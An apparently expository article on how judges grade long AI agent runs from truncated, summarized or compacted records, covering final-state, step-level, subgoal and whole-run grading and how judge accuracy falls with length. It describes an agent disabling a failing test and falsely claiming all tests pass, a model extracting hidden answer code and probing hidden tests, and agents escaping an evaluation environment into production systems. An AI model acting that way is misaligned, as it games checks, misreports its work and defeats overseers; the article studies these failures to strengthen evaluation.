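# Judging long AI agent runs from truncated or summarized records

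## What an agent's run contains and why its judge may not see all of it

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions as well as write text. Software called a harness runs the model in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as a shell command, a file edit or a click, and the harness carries it out. The harness then adds the result, such as the command's output or a screenshot, to the model's input before the model picks its next action. An action and the resulting observation make up a step. A run, also called a trajectory, is the full ordered record of the agent's reasoning, actions and observations on one task. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for engineers, distinguishes the run from the outcome, which is the state of the environment after the agent stops. For example, a flight-booking agent may end its run by saying that it has booked the flight, but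 the outcome is whether the booking database contains a reservation.

People grade runs to find out how good an agent is and to make it better. In reinforcement learning, the grade becomes a reward, a number that the training algorithm uses to make highly graded behaviour more likely. The model being judged and trained is called the policy. A short program often does the grading when it can check the result. Much agent work can't be checked this way, so a judge grades it instead, which may be a person, a language model, or a model with tools of its own.

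Suppose an agent has to repair a failing software build. It takes 200 steps of about 1,000 tokens each (a token is the unit in which language models read and write, a little shorter than an average English word). At step 37 one test keeps failing, and the agent disables it. It spends the remaining steps on genuine repairs and then reports that all tests pass, which is true of the tests that still run. The judge has 200,000 tokens to review, and the evidence that matters is the one short edit at step 37.

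That length is not unusual. On *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of professional workflows on a desktop computer, Claude Opus 4.7 averages 318.4 steps per task. In *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model that judged computer-use runs took in about 145,000 tokens per task. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 failed runs whose records had a median size of 286,000 tokens. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) examined a single AI research evaluation that generated almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them in sub-agents to which the main agent had delegated work.

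### Four reasons for a partial view

A language model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) distinguishes this limit of the model from the number of steps in a task, because people use "long-context" and "long-horizon" almost interchangeably. When a task takes too many steps for the model's window, the record doesn't fit. *KVMem* (Chai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the window of Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, at 256,000 tokens, and the runs in current agent benchmarks at anything from hundreds of thousands of tokens to several million. The build repair would just fit, but a run with twice the steps would not. A run can also exceed other limits before it fills the window. Wang and colleagues sent each run in one request, with up to hundreds of screenshots and some 500 megabytes of data, and only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models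 accepted it. Claude, Gemini and open models returned errors over payload size, image count or context window. *VitaBench* (2025), a benchmark of multi-turn service tasks, avoids the overflow by having its judge read one segment at a time and carry forward a tally of the criteria that the agent has met.

A judge can misread a record even when all of it fits in the context window. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding with increasing amounts of text in the input. Performance fell by between 13.9% and 85% at lengths well within what the models supposedly support, even when they could retrieve every relevant fact. Those models were solving problems, not judging agents, but judges seem to have the same trouble. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), judges' accuracy held below about 4,000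 tokens and dropped sharply above 32,000. Runs can also end smoothly after a mistake. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) shows a 115-step recording paired with an instruction that asks for a logo containing a triangle. The person recorded draws a pentagon, then does the recolouring and export as requested, so the run looks like a success to any judge that never checks the shape.

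The agent has a context window too. When its history grows long, the harness usually pauses the agent, has a model summarize the work so far, and lets the agent continue from the summary instead of the full history. This is called compaction. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) describes it as the default in several widely used agent frameworks, and according to *Slipstream* (2026), harnesses trigger it well before the window is full. The 13-million-token evaluation went through eight compactions, so no single context ever held the whole run, not even the agent's own. A judge that asks such an agent at the end what it did early on, or grades only its final context, gets a summary of the early work, and perhaps a summary of summaries. If a compaction at step 80 of the build repair reduced the first stretch to "parser tests fixed", nothing in the agent's later context contradicts the claim that all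 tests pass.

Whoever runs the agent can avoid this loss by having the harness log every step while the agent works from the summary. The system in *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) does this and uses the full execution record to assess the outcome. *SemaClaw* (2026) points out that when a system discards the history, compaction errors are silent and can't be undone. Outside evaluators have a related problem that better logging on their side won't fix. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, introducing their paper *Emerging Trends in AI Agent Evaluation*, note that leading laboratories now release summaries of their models' reasoning instead of the raw text.

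Judging a full record also takes time and money. The human annotators of *OSWorld-Pro* needed between 5 and 20 hours per task, and Pilditch and colleagues observe that reviewers' time cannot grow in proportion to the volume of transcripts. A model reads faster, but every token costs money, and training can require verdicts on a great many runs. So developers may give the judge a shortened record even when the full one would fit in its context window and the judge would read it well.

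### The same view gets the same score

A run is a sequence of steps τ = (s₁, s₂, …, s_N), where each step s_t contains an action, the observation that followed and any recorded reasoning. The judge receives a view of the run, φ(τ), which might be the closing message, the final files, every tenth step, a summary or the whole record, in which case φ(τ) = τ. Because a model judge samples its output, its score for a run on task x follows a probability distribution, J(· | x, φ(τ)).

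The run enters that expression only through φ. For any two runs with φ(τ₁) = φ(τ₂), it follows that

J(· | x, φ(τ₁)) = J(· | x, φ(τ₂)).

This does not depend on how capable J is. Chai and colleagues make the argument about agents that work from compacted histories. When two different histories produce the same summary, an agent that has only the summary cannot answer a question whose answer depends on how the histories differ. The same argument applies to judges.

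In the build repair example, let τ_fix be a run in which the agent repairs the fault behind the failing test, and τ_off the run in which it disables the test at step 37. Suppose the judge sees only the task and the closing report, which is identical in both runs. If the judge approves that report with probability p, it is right about τ_fix with probability p and right about τ_off with probability 1 − p, which averages to one half whatever p is. Making the judge more suspicious lowers p, which improves its accuracy on τ_off but reduces its accuracy on τ_fix by the same amount. Knowing the share q of runs ending in this report that had a test disabled helps a little, because the judge can always guess the more common kind, but it will still be wrong about at least a share of these runs equal to the smaller of q and 1 − q. If the score is used as a reward, it does not favor the repair over disabling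 the test, which is usually less work.

Add the list of changed files to the view and the two runs come apart, with the same judge.

Model-written summaries vary from one attempt to the next, so two runs rarely share one fixed view. The argument then implies that the rates at which a judge flags the two runs can differ by at most the total variation distance between their distributions of views, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same set of views. Suppose 30% of the summaries of τ_off mention the disabled test, and the remaining 70% look just like summaries of τ_fix. No judge working from one such summary can flag τ_off more than 30 percentage points more often than τ_fix.

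When a view is much shorter than the run, some different runs will produce the same view. *You don't need long context* (2026) illustrates this with an agent that keeps tossing a coin and has a fixed budget for its summary. The summary must eventually lose some of the outcomes, because n tosses have 2ⁿ possible sequences and a summary of b bits can distinguish at most 2ᵇ. This does no harm when the runs that share a view deserve the same grade. A judge doesn't need the 200 steps to decide whether the final code compiles, but to decide whether the agent got there by fixing things, it needs a view that keeps some trace of step 37.

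### What a real judge can gain from reading less

An ideal reader never gains from seeing the shorter view φ(τ) instead of the full run τ, because it could compute φ(τ) from τ itself, simulating any randomness in φ. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) applies the same reasoning to agents that compact repeatedly. Each compaction runs on the output of an earlier one, so it can only discard more. The summarizer also has to choose what to keep before anyone has asked the question that will matter.

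Real judges overlook things, and a shorter view leaves them less to overlook. Let A*(φ) be the accuracy of an ideal reader of the view φ, A*(full) its accuracy on the whole run, and A_J(φ) the accuracy of the actual judge. The judge's shortfall then splits into two parts:

A*(full) − A_J(φ) = [A*(full) − A*(φ)] + [A*(φ) − A_J(φ)].

The left bracket is the omission loss, which comes from what the view leaves out, and the right bracket is the reading loss, which comes from what the judge misses in the view. Neither can be negative. Cutting more from a view never lowers the omission loss, but it may lower the reading loss by more than it raises the omission loss.

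Some invented numbers for the build repair show how close the choice between the full log and a summary can be. Suppose a judge that reads all 200,000 tokens notices the disabled test 60% of the time. The judge notices it 95% of the time when given a short summary that mentions it, and never when the summary leaves it out. If the summarizer mentions it in 80% of cases, the detection rate is 76%, so the summary is better. If the summarizer mentions it in half of them, the rate is 47.5% and the full log is better. The two are equal when the summarizer mentions it about 63% of the time. A developer who hasn't measured how often the summarizer keeps such details can't know which is better for a given set-up.

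Some models do seem to work better from a short selection of evidence than from a whole record. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* proposes having the model first recite the evidence it has found and then solve the problem from that, which turns a long task into a short one. *Automated Trajectory Evaluation for Mobile Agents via Step-Level Consequence Reasoning and Aggregation* (2026) takes a similar approach with a judge for phone-operating agents, which bases its verdict on short evidence about each step plus the final screen. Lù and colleagues gave the same models either a whole computer-use run in one request or tools to search it. Searching raised GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on good and bad runs) from 68.6% to 80.9%, but lowered Qwen 3.6 27B's from 77.6% to 70.4%. The best way to present a run therefore seems to depend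 on the judge model, and a result for one model is weak evidence about another.

A judge's verdicts can also change considerably when it sees more of the run. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026), a judge scored 2,849 actions from 167 runs by how much each contributed to progress. At first it saw only the history up to each action. Showing it what happened immediately afterwards shifted an action's rank within its run by 1.95 places on average, and showing it the whole run shifted the rank by 3.30. These figures don't show whether the rankings improved.

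### When people supervise through AI judges

A partial view matters a great deal when people rely on AI to check AI. In July 2026, agents driven by OpenAI models got out of an evaluation environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators recovered more than 70,000 agent messages and files, and Raj and colleagues report that each pass over the record found evidence that earlier ones had missed. Other agents did some of the searching, and Chen, Rabanser and their co-authors note that the evaluators acknowledged the limitations and biases of this approach.

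By the same-view argument, a judge about as capable as the policy can supervise it only if the evidence reaches the judge. A copy of the policy that graded the build repair from the closing report would average one half, like any other judge. Experiments by Raj and colleagues on finding the root cause of failed runs also suggest that a judge's performance depends on the evidence it sees. Prompting Claude Opus 4.8 to keep looking for evidence it had not yet examined raised its F1 score (a measure that combines missed causes and false ones) from 0.471 to 0.608, while only asking it to reconsider its answer raised the score to 0.479. With the extra searching, some lower-tier models overtook higher-tier ones from the same family.

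A human supervisor usually sees even less than the judge. The supervisor reads the judge's report on its view of the run, ψ(φ(τ)), and cannot recover from it what φ dropped. Pilditch and colleagues warn that badly used judge models end up "replacing unread transcripts with unverifiable claims". Their tool links each label a judge assigns to the turns it came from, so a reviewer who doubts the label can read the record at that point.

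## Choosing what to grade: the final state, each step or the whole run

How much of a run the judge needs to see depends on what is being graded. Final-state grading scores only the answer, the files, or the state of the environment when the agent stops. The judge needs the task and that end state, however many steps led to it. Step-level grading scores each step separately, so the judge needs the step and enough of the earlier history to understand it. Whole-run grading gives one verdict on the result and how the agent reached it, so the judge needs the end state and the full record, or at least a version of the record that keeps whatever could change the verdict.

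In the build repair, a final-state judge runs the test suite. A step-level judge evaluates whether the edit at step 37 was a good move. A whole-run judge has to connect that edit with a claim the agent makes at step 200.

### Grading the final state

Checking a final state with a program takes no more work after 2,000 steps than after 20. τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer-service requests from simulated users, compares the database at the end of the conversation with a known goal state and checks that the agent gave the user the required information. Final-state grading also leaves the agent free to work in its own way. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows, does not require a particular sequence of actions, and the agent may ask the user extra questions if the result still meets every requirement. A judge that compared each run with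 a reference solution might give a lower score to an agent that found a better solution.

The check itself can fail a correct run or miss a harmful one. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a data-analysis task that didn't specify rounding. The agent computed the right average prices and rounded them to two decimals, but the benchmark marked the answer wrong because its reference file kept full precision. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) points out that a check for a stolen file at one location misses the same file if the agent saves it under another name.

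Side effects are harder to grade because a goal state usually lists what should change, not everything that shouldn't. The evaluator in *One Success Isn't Reliability* compares the database before and after the run to reject duplicate tickets or changes to unrelated objects. One of the judges that Setia and colleagues tested could inspect only the final state, and it missed a harmful deletion because, without the starting state, it couldn't tell a deleted file from one that had never existed. Some effects, such as telling a customer something confidential, leave no trace in the state, so the benchmark needs separate checks on what the agent said.

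Final-state grading also gives no credit for partial progress. Wang and colleagues note that an agent that fails at the first subgoal and one that fails at the ninth both score zero if neither produces the final files. On tasks of hundreds of steps, most runs may score zero, and a developer can't tell from those scores which of two failing agents is better.

### When the result is right and the method is not

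Cheating can make final-state grades almost meaningless as a measure of ability. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had this problem in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model itself runs (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

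METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment, or using strategies that the task disallows, instead of solving the task as intended. It detected more of this from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had run in the same harness. On one task the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. On another it packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. The estimated time horizon then depended on what METR did with such runs:

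| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The model and its runs are the same in every row. A grader that checked only whether the final submission passed would get the figure in the bottom row, which is about 24 times the top one. METR considers none of the figures a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left it with no data on several informative long tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks in the suite are meant to take 16 hours or more, so a few verdicts can change the upper estimates a lot. The standard method also has problems, because METR can only fail the cheating it detects, and a model that cheated on a task might have been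 able to do it honestly. METR instead relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the general trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals.

### Grading the whole run

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for the same kind of gap in customer service. They had GPT-5 review runs that τ-bench had scored as successes, using the company policy, the correct solution and the entire transcript. GPT-5 checked, among other things, whether the agent followed the policy, described it correctly, did what it claimed to have done, and accurately reported the data its tools returned. It found violations in 27–78% of these runs. Disqualifying runs with violations reduced the share of tasks that an agent passed in all four attempts from 18–58% to 2–24%.

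How bad this is depends on the violations. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined runs with a perfect score on τ²-bench, a related benchmark. In one frequent violation, the agent wrote to the user and called a tool in the same message, which the protocol forbids but which needn't affect the customer. In 11 other instances the agent did arithmetic itself instead of using the required calculator, which is riskier, though the answer may well be right. Whoever sets up whole-run grading has to decide which violations cancel a success, or good work will fail on formalities. The figures from Cao and colleagues also need some caution because GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the agents judged. The three researchers read 131 cases by hand and confirmed that each model had its own pattern of violations. They also found faults in τ-bench itself, including contradictory reward signals and simulated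 users whose behaviour led to accidental successes.

A program can sometimes grade a whole run in place of a model. *GroundEval* (2026) has developers specify which evidence an agent may use and where it must look, and a program checks the record against those rules. In one of its examples, an agent searches only Jira, a system for tracking work, and reports that no review of an incident exists. The answer may be true, but the agent hasn't looked in enough places to know. However long the log is, a program can check which systems the agent searched without missing entries in the middle, but it can't detect a violation that no rule covers.

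The record of a run can also omit things that the final state shows. Setia and colleagues kept the judge model and the definitions of harm fixed and varied only the evidence. One judge read the record, and the other inspected the final state with read-only tools. Both judges gave a verdict on 127 cases of real harm. They both caught 66, only the state judge caught 33, only the record judge caught 10, and both missed 18. In one case the agent had stored a decoy payment card instead of the user's own, but the record showed only that a write had occurred. The record judge did better in cases where the agent had complied with a harmful instruction but had not changed its environment.

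How well the record judge does seems to depend heavily on the kind of action, since a reader can tell what a shell command does from its text but can't tell what a click does from the click alone. In the browser tasks, the record judge caught only 23% of the harms, against 95% for the state judge. On OS-Harm, a set of desktop tasks, the record judge was slightly ahead, 67% to 64%, and raised fewer false alarms on the 86 harmless runs (6, against 14). Flagging a run whenever either judge flagged it would have caught 86% of all the harms. Giving one judge both kinds of evidence worked less well. On OS-Harm, that judge made about half as many tool calls as the state-only judge and missed more harms. A developer who wants a verdict on the whole run may therefore do better to combine the verdicts of two separate judges.

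### Grading each step

A judge that grades step 37 of the build repair can ignore the 163 steps that follow, and it can raise an alarm while the agent is still working. The developer can also use its score to find where the run went wrong.

The idea comes from work on mathematical reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman et al., 2022) found that feedback on final answers alone (outcome supervision) led to about as many correct answers as feedback on every step (process supervision). But with outcome supervision, at least 12.4% of the correct answers rested on faulty reasoning, against 3.8% with process supervision. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) used a stronger model, harder problems and 800,000 human labels on individual steps, and found that process supervision was also clearly better at picking out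 solutions with correct answers.

In mathematics, a wrong step rarely leads to the right answer, so rewarding right answers also discourages wrong steps. Uesato and colleagues anticipated that in other domains bad behaviour can help to produce a highly rated result. This happens in agent work when an agent disables a test to make the suite pass.

This affects a common way of scoring steps without human labels, which *MM-PRM* (2025) describes. Starting from a given point in a solution, a program has the model continue K times and takes the share of continuations that succeed:

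V̂(s₁, …, s_t) = (1/K) · Σₖ R(τₖ),

where τₖ is the k-th continuation after step t, and R is 1 if its final result is correct and 0 otherwise. Suppose that 40 of 100 continuations from step 36 of the build repair end with a passing suite, and 70 of 100 from step 37, when the failing test no longer runs. The estimate rises from 0.40 to 0.70, so disabling the test looks like one of the best moves in the run. The step scores are averages of final-state grades and have the same blind spot. The problem gets worse if a developer uses them as rewards in training.

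A judge that reads the step itself can object to the edit, but the record up to that point may not show what the edit is for. Suppose another run is identical through step 37, but the agent disabled the test to get at the other errors and restores it at step 150. By the same-view argument, a judge that sees only the history up to step 37 must give both edits the same score, although one is a cheat and the other is ordinary debugging.

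Pisupati and colleagues built their dataset with judges that graded each step without seeing later ones. For each step, the judge received what the agent had seen at that point, the agent's output and the list of available tools. It did not see its own verdicts on earlier steps. The researchers chose this setup because a judge that has to intervene during a run has no other information. To partly make up for the missing later steps, their prompt tells the judge to assume that the agent will next do whatever it has said it will do. Human annotators, who could read the whole run, then rated every error the judges had flagged in 225 runs on τ-bench and DA-Code, a data-science benchmark.

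The annotators fully agreed with 555 of the 1,131 flags. In 289 cases the judge had picked the right step but explained the error badly, and in 287 it should not have flagged the step. In one of those 287, the judge prematurely criticised a reasonable intermediate step in a data analysis.

It's hard to say how many of the 287 came from the judges' lack of hindsight, because the same judges didn't also grade the full runs. Careless reading must account for many of them. With little reasoning, GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, made 453 flags, of which 41% were unfounded. With more reasoning and the same view, it made 430, of which 16% were unfounded. The study also can't show how many errors the judges missed. Annotators only rated flags, so a judge's failure to flag the disabled test would not appear in the data. Measuring missed errors requires runs with known faults, such as those in which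 researchers plant a silent fault.

Small errors add up when a developer combines many step scores into one grade. Lightman and colleagues score a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. If a judge gives every step 0.99, a ten-step solution scores 0.90 and a 200-step run scores 0.13. Similarly, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of good steps, independently of one another, will flag at least one step in 87% of flawless 200-step runs. Failing every run that contains a flagged step may be reasonable for short proofs, but it would reject most 200-step runs, even flawless ones.

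### Grading subgoals

OSWorld-Pro takes a middle course by splitting each task into subgoals and asking which ones the agent completed. Wang and colleagues chose this over the method from mathematics, where a judge looks for the first wrong step, because computer tasks usually allow many routes to the goal. The benchmark has 305 tasks with 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task, and each subgoal builds on the one before it. In one task the agent creates a spreadsheet of revenue and expenses, adds totals and a chart, writes a report that uses the figures, and then puts the chart into a presentation.

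A language model drafted the subgoals and people corrected them. Annotators then went through recorded runs, which averaged 55 steps, and labelled each step in a fixed order:

1. Which subgoal was the agent working on?
2. Was that subgoal feasible in this environment?
3. Did the step make observable progress towards it?
4. Did the step complete it?

This produced 67,264 labels and took annotators 5 to 20 hours per task. A reviewer labelled the same run independently and sent the work back if the two disagreed on more than 5% of the steps. Some of the rules depend on hindsight. For example, if an agent restarts a subgoal, only the final attempt can count as completing it, so applying the rule requires knowing what the agent did afterwards.

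Wang and colleagues tried several designs for a model judge. They first asked about each pair of step and subgoal separately. With k steps and m subgoals, that takes up to k × m requests for each of the four questions, or 1,800 for a 200-step run with nine subgoals. The requests could run in parallel, but they didn't tell the judge which subgoals the agent had already reached. Next they sent one request per step, along with a list of the subgoals that earlier steps had targeted. This cut the number of requests to k, but each had to wait for the one before it. The judge was mostly reusing information from its earlier requests, so they switched to sending the whole run in a single request. Their appendix prints the prompts for all of these designs but no scores for the discarded ones, so the single request is the simplest design but may or may not be the most accurate.

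The best judge was GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting. The human column below shows how well the reviewers' independent labels matched the annotators'. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "yes" and "no", so a rare answer counts as much as a common one.

| What the judge had to decide | GPT-5.6 Sol | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent complete the subgoal by the end? (% correct) | 94.1 | 95.6 |
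| Did this step complete it? (macro-F1) | 94.3 | 97.6 |
| Did this step make progress? (macro-F1) | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Was the subgoal feasible? (macro-F1) | 61.9 | 91.6 |

The judge is nearly as good as a person at telling what got done, and it costs about 82 cents per task. It is much worse at the other two questions. The human annotators worked from the same recordings as the judge, so most of the shortfall must be reading loss rather than omission loss. Wang and colleagues suspect that these questions are more subjective. A menu option can look unavailable until someone opens the right submenu, and a step that adds both a feature and a bug could count as progress or not. The annotators agreed with each other somewhat less on these labels, but the difference is far too small to explain a 30-point gap. More reasoning lowered the judge's score on feasibility, from 67.5 with none to 61.9 at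 the maximum. The judge became too optimistic, calling subgoals infeasible 5.1% of the time, while the annotators did so 15.3% of the time.

Subgoal grades show things that a final-state grade misses. Claude Opus 5 sometimes completed every subgoal but spent more than 50 steps on actions unrelated to any of them. But findings about wasted steps rely on the judge's progress labels, so they are less trustworthy than the totals for completed subgoals.

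Splitting a task into subgoals won't expose cheating unless one of the subgoals rules it out. If the last subgoal of the build repair is "the test suite passes", an agent that disables the test still completes it. To catch this, the list would need a subgoal such as "every original test still runs". The method also suits some tasks better than others, and Wang and colleagues left out tasks whose subgoals didn't depend on one another.

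### Which target suits which task

Uesato and colleagues suggest using outcome-based feedback when there is a reliable and complete measure of success, and process-based feedback otherwise. For agents, completeness is usually harder to achieve than reliability, since a test suite can reliably check the code without checking whether the agent changed the tests.

| Kind of task | What to grade | What the judge needs |
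|---|---|---|
| The result is checkable and any lawful method will do, such as converting files or updating records | Final state | The state before and after the run |
| Rules govern the method, such as identity checks before a refund or a ban on looking up test answers | Whole run | The rules, the full record and the end state |
| Someone can still stop the agent, for example before it makes a payment | Each step | The history up to that step |
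| The task is long, its parts come in a fixed order, and most agents don't finish | Subgoals | The list of subgoals and the whole run |

One task may need more than one of these kinds of grading. For the build repair, a developer can run the tests and compare the test files with the originals, which takes a few seconds and catches the edit at step 37. If the agent could also have passed by copying answers from somewhere it shouldn't have looked, the final files may show nothing unusual, and a judge has to read the run.

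## How a judge's accuracy changes as the run gets longer

A judge that grades a whole run has to read most of it, but it stops reading reliably beyond some length. That length varies with the judge, the kind of run and the question the judge has to answer, so an evaluator has to measure it.

### Measuring the curve

The evaluator needs runs whose correct grades are already known. They sort these runs into bins by the number of tokens the judge receives, then plot the judge's accuracy in each bin next to the accuracy of guessing.

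The accuracy a judge can get by guessing sometimes changes with run length. A judge that guesses which of two runs is better will be right half the time at any length. With pass-or-fail verdicts, accuracy from guessing depends on how many runs fail. If half of the short runs fail and 90% of the long ones do, a judge that fails every run scores 50% on the short runs and 90% on the long ones, so it seems to improve with length. Balanced accuracy avoids this, because that judge scores 50% at both lengths.

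*DeFA* (2026), a method for tracing a failure to the step that caused it, found the exact step in 45.8% of runs with 11–32 steps and 17.2% of runs with 33–130 steps. Guessing the faulty step also gets harder as runs get longer, and a random guess would be right at most 9% of the time in the first group and 3% in the second. The method was at least five times as accurate as random guessing in both groups.

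Each bin also needs enough runs. The 95% margin of error is about 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of runs. At an accuracy near 50%, the margin is 18 percentage points with 30 runs, 8 with 150 and 5 with 400.

Separating length from difficulty is the hardest part, because agents take more steps on harder tasks. In *CodeTracer* (2026), models looked for the steps that caused coding runs to fail. Harder tasks had longer runs, and the models used roughly twice as many tokens on the hard tasks. Suppose a judge is right about 80% of easy pairs and 60% of hard pairs, whatever their length. If 90% of the short pairs are easy and 90% of the long pairs are hard, its accuracy falls from 78% on short pairs to 62% on long ones, even though length itself has no effect.

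The simplest remedy is to plot a separate curve for each kind of task and level of difficulty. A stricter remedy is to vary the length of the same run. In the build repair, the evaluator could keep step 37 and the closing report, add or remove routine steps, and give the judge versions with 50, 100, 200 and 400 steps. The evaluator can also plant the fault, as Mohammadi does in *trajectory-judge* (2026). Padding is somewhat artificial, though, because a judge may find filler easier to skip than real debugging.

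### Plan-RewardBench

Plan-RewardBench, the benchmark in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, has 1,171 pairs of runs. The runs in each pair share a task and tools, and the judge has to pick the better one. The pairs cover four kinds of situation: unsafe requests, tasks for which the tools are irrelevant or missing, complex planning, and recovery from tool errors. The benchmark divides complex planning by difficulty and by whether the user speaks once or several times, which makes seven groups in all.

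The researchers had several models attempt each task repeatedly, and 70% of the runs are these attempts, unaltered. In another 8%, a program inserted a fault, such as a dropped constraint. The other 22% are near misses, made by having a model lightly edit the agent's text in a good run without changing the tool calls or outputs. A panel of model judges scored each run from 1 to 5, and the researchers paired high scorers with lower ones, controlling for length so that it wouldn't reveal which run was better. They then had a model compare the two runs directly and dropped the pairs on which it disagreed with the scores.

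Two people also chose the better run in each of 291 pairs. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.71 on complex planning to 0.86 on unsafe requests. This shows that people can agree on which run is better, but these scores don't measure how often the two agreed with the labels, which came from models.

The best of the 21 judges, Qwen-Plus, averaged 69.96% accuracy across the seven groups, though some of the runs it judged were its own. On hard planning over several user turns, no judge scored above 68.77%. GPT-5 scored 45.82% there, but it was the best judge on unsafe requests, at 84.80%. A judge that is right 70% of the time can still be useful. When Qwen-Plus chose among four attempts by an agent on a separate tool-use benchmark, the agent's score rose from 48.7 to 55.1. A perfect chooser would have raised it to 61.5.

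Judges' accuracy held steady on runs below about 4,000 tokens and dropped sharply on runs above 32,000. In that longest range, several judges did worse than guessing, and accuracy fell fastest for judges that compared two runs. The researchers think this is probably because those judges had to read both runs at once.

### How much the longest pairs show

The drop in accuracy above 32,000 tokens is based on little data. The longest single run has 29,622 tokens, including the tool descriptions, so only an input containing two runs can exceed 32,000. Only three of the seven groups, error recovery and the two groups of hard planning tasks, have runs long enough to form such pairs, and their pairs average between about 8,700 and 13,100 tokens. Given these averages, at most 172 pairs can exceed 32,000 tokens, and only if the other pairs in the three groups were nearly empty. The real number is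 probably a few dozen or fewer. With 30 pairs, an accuracy of 40% would be consistent with guessing.

Longer runs also tend to come from harder tasks. GPT-5 scored 83.9% on easy planning tasks with a single user turn and 62.2% on the hard ones, whose runs are about three and a half times as long. The easy groups have no runs long enough for the top bin, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from harder tasks rather than longer runs.

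The pattern changes when the pairs are sorted by number of turns instead of tokens. Model judges that compared two runs were right 60.2% of the time on runs of 1–5 turns, 71.8% on runs of 16–20 and 65.8% on runs of 31 or more. Reward models that gave each run a single number fell to 52.0% on the longest runs. The judges that lost the most accuracy with more tokens therefore held up best with more turns. This might be due to long tool outputs or to noise from a bin with few pairs.

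These judges probably get worse somewhere in the tens of thousands of tokens, but the benchmark can't show exactly where. It also provides little evidence about much longer runs, because its longest possible pair is less than a quarter as long as the build repair.

### Comparing two runs or scoring one

A pairwise judge can look for the places where two runs differ, so it doesn't need an absolute standard. But it has to read both runs. To compare a build repair that fixes the fault with one that disables the test, the judge would have to read about 400,000 tokens.

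The order of the two runs can also affect the verdict. *MemoryRewardBench* (2026), a test of how well reward models judge the handling of long-term memory, found that accuracy fell as the records got longer and that some models gave inconsistent answers when the candidates appeared in reverse order. To address this, Plan-RewardBench presents each pair in both orders and averages the results, which again doubles the amount the judge has to read.

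It's not clear whether pairwise comparison or single-run scoring is better for long runs. In Plan-RewardBench, the pairwise judges were all models that write a critique and then choose, while the single-run scorers were all reward models that output only a number. A fair test would use the same model for both formats.

### What the judges get wrong

*Aligning Agents via Planning* also describes how the judges fail. When a user changes a request partway through, weak judges often favor the agent that completed the original plan. When no tool is relevant, judges tend to prefer an agent that calls tools over one that answers directly, so an agent could improve its grade by making unnecessary calls. Judges also give credit for retrying a failed call, even when the retry is identical.

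Judges may excuse a late violation after many good turns. In one pair of runs, an agent helps hospital staff with a checklist and a faulty dashboard for more than thirty messages. The user then asks for a script to switch off a badge check on the hospital's kiosks. In the preferred run, the agent declines and suggests asking for an emergency exception, while in the other it writes the script.

Some of these errors are unrelated to length. The runs with irrelevant tools average 2.2 turns and about 1,400 tokens, so long inputs can't explain why judges favor needless tool calls. But a judge does have to connect distant parts of a run to notice that a request was superseded, and it has to weigh one bad step against many good ones when a violation comes late, as in the build repair.

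### Reward models on longer inputs

*LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) spread its data more evenly, with 150 cases in each of seven length ranges up to 128,000 tokens, for each of two kinds of task. Four models chose the better of two answers based on a text. On texts under 1,000 tokens, most did well, and one was nearly perfect on questions about a single document. At 4,000 tokens all four scored below 50%, and none recovered consistently at greater lengths. The texts weren't agent runs, however, and the models, which included Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-8B, are old by 2026 standards.

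Scores far below 50% on a two-way choice are odd, because random guessing would be right about half the time. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0% on one kind of task at 128,000 tokens. Tang and colleagues found that on long inputs the models often ignored the required answer format or gave explanations that contradicted their choices. The accuracy curve therefore probably reflects both misreading and failure to return a usable verdict. Counting the two kinds of error separately would be useful, since a developer can detect a malformed answer and ask again.

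Tang and colleagues also trained models to judge long inputs. They had a strong model grade answers using only the relevant passages, then put the removed passages back and kept the grade. A second stage of training rewarded consistent explanations. Together, the two stages raised Qwen3-8B's average on the full benchmark from 31.3% to 43.9%, above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 40.9%. But guessing would score 37.5% on that mix of tasks, so the trained model was only about six points better than chance.

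### Finding errors in long traces

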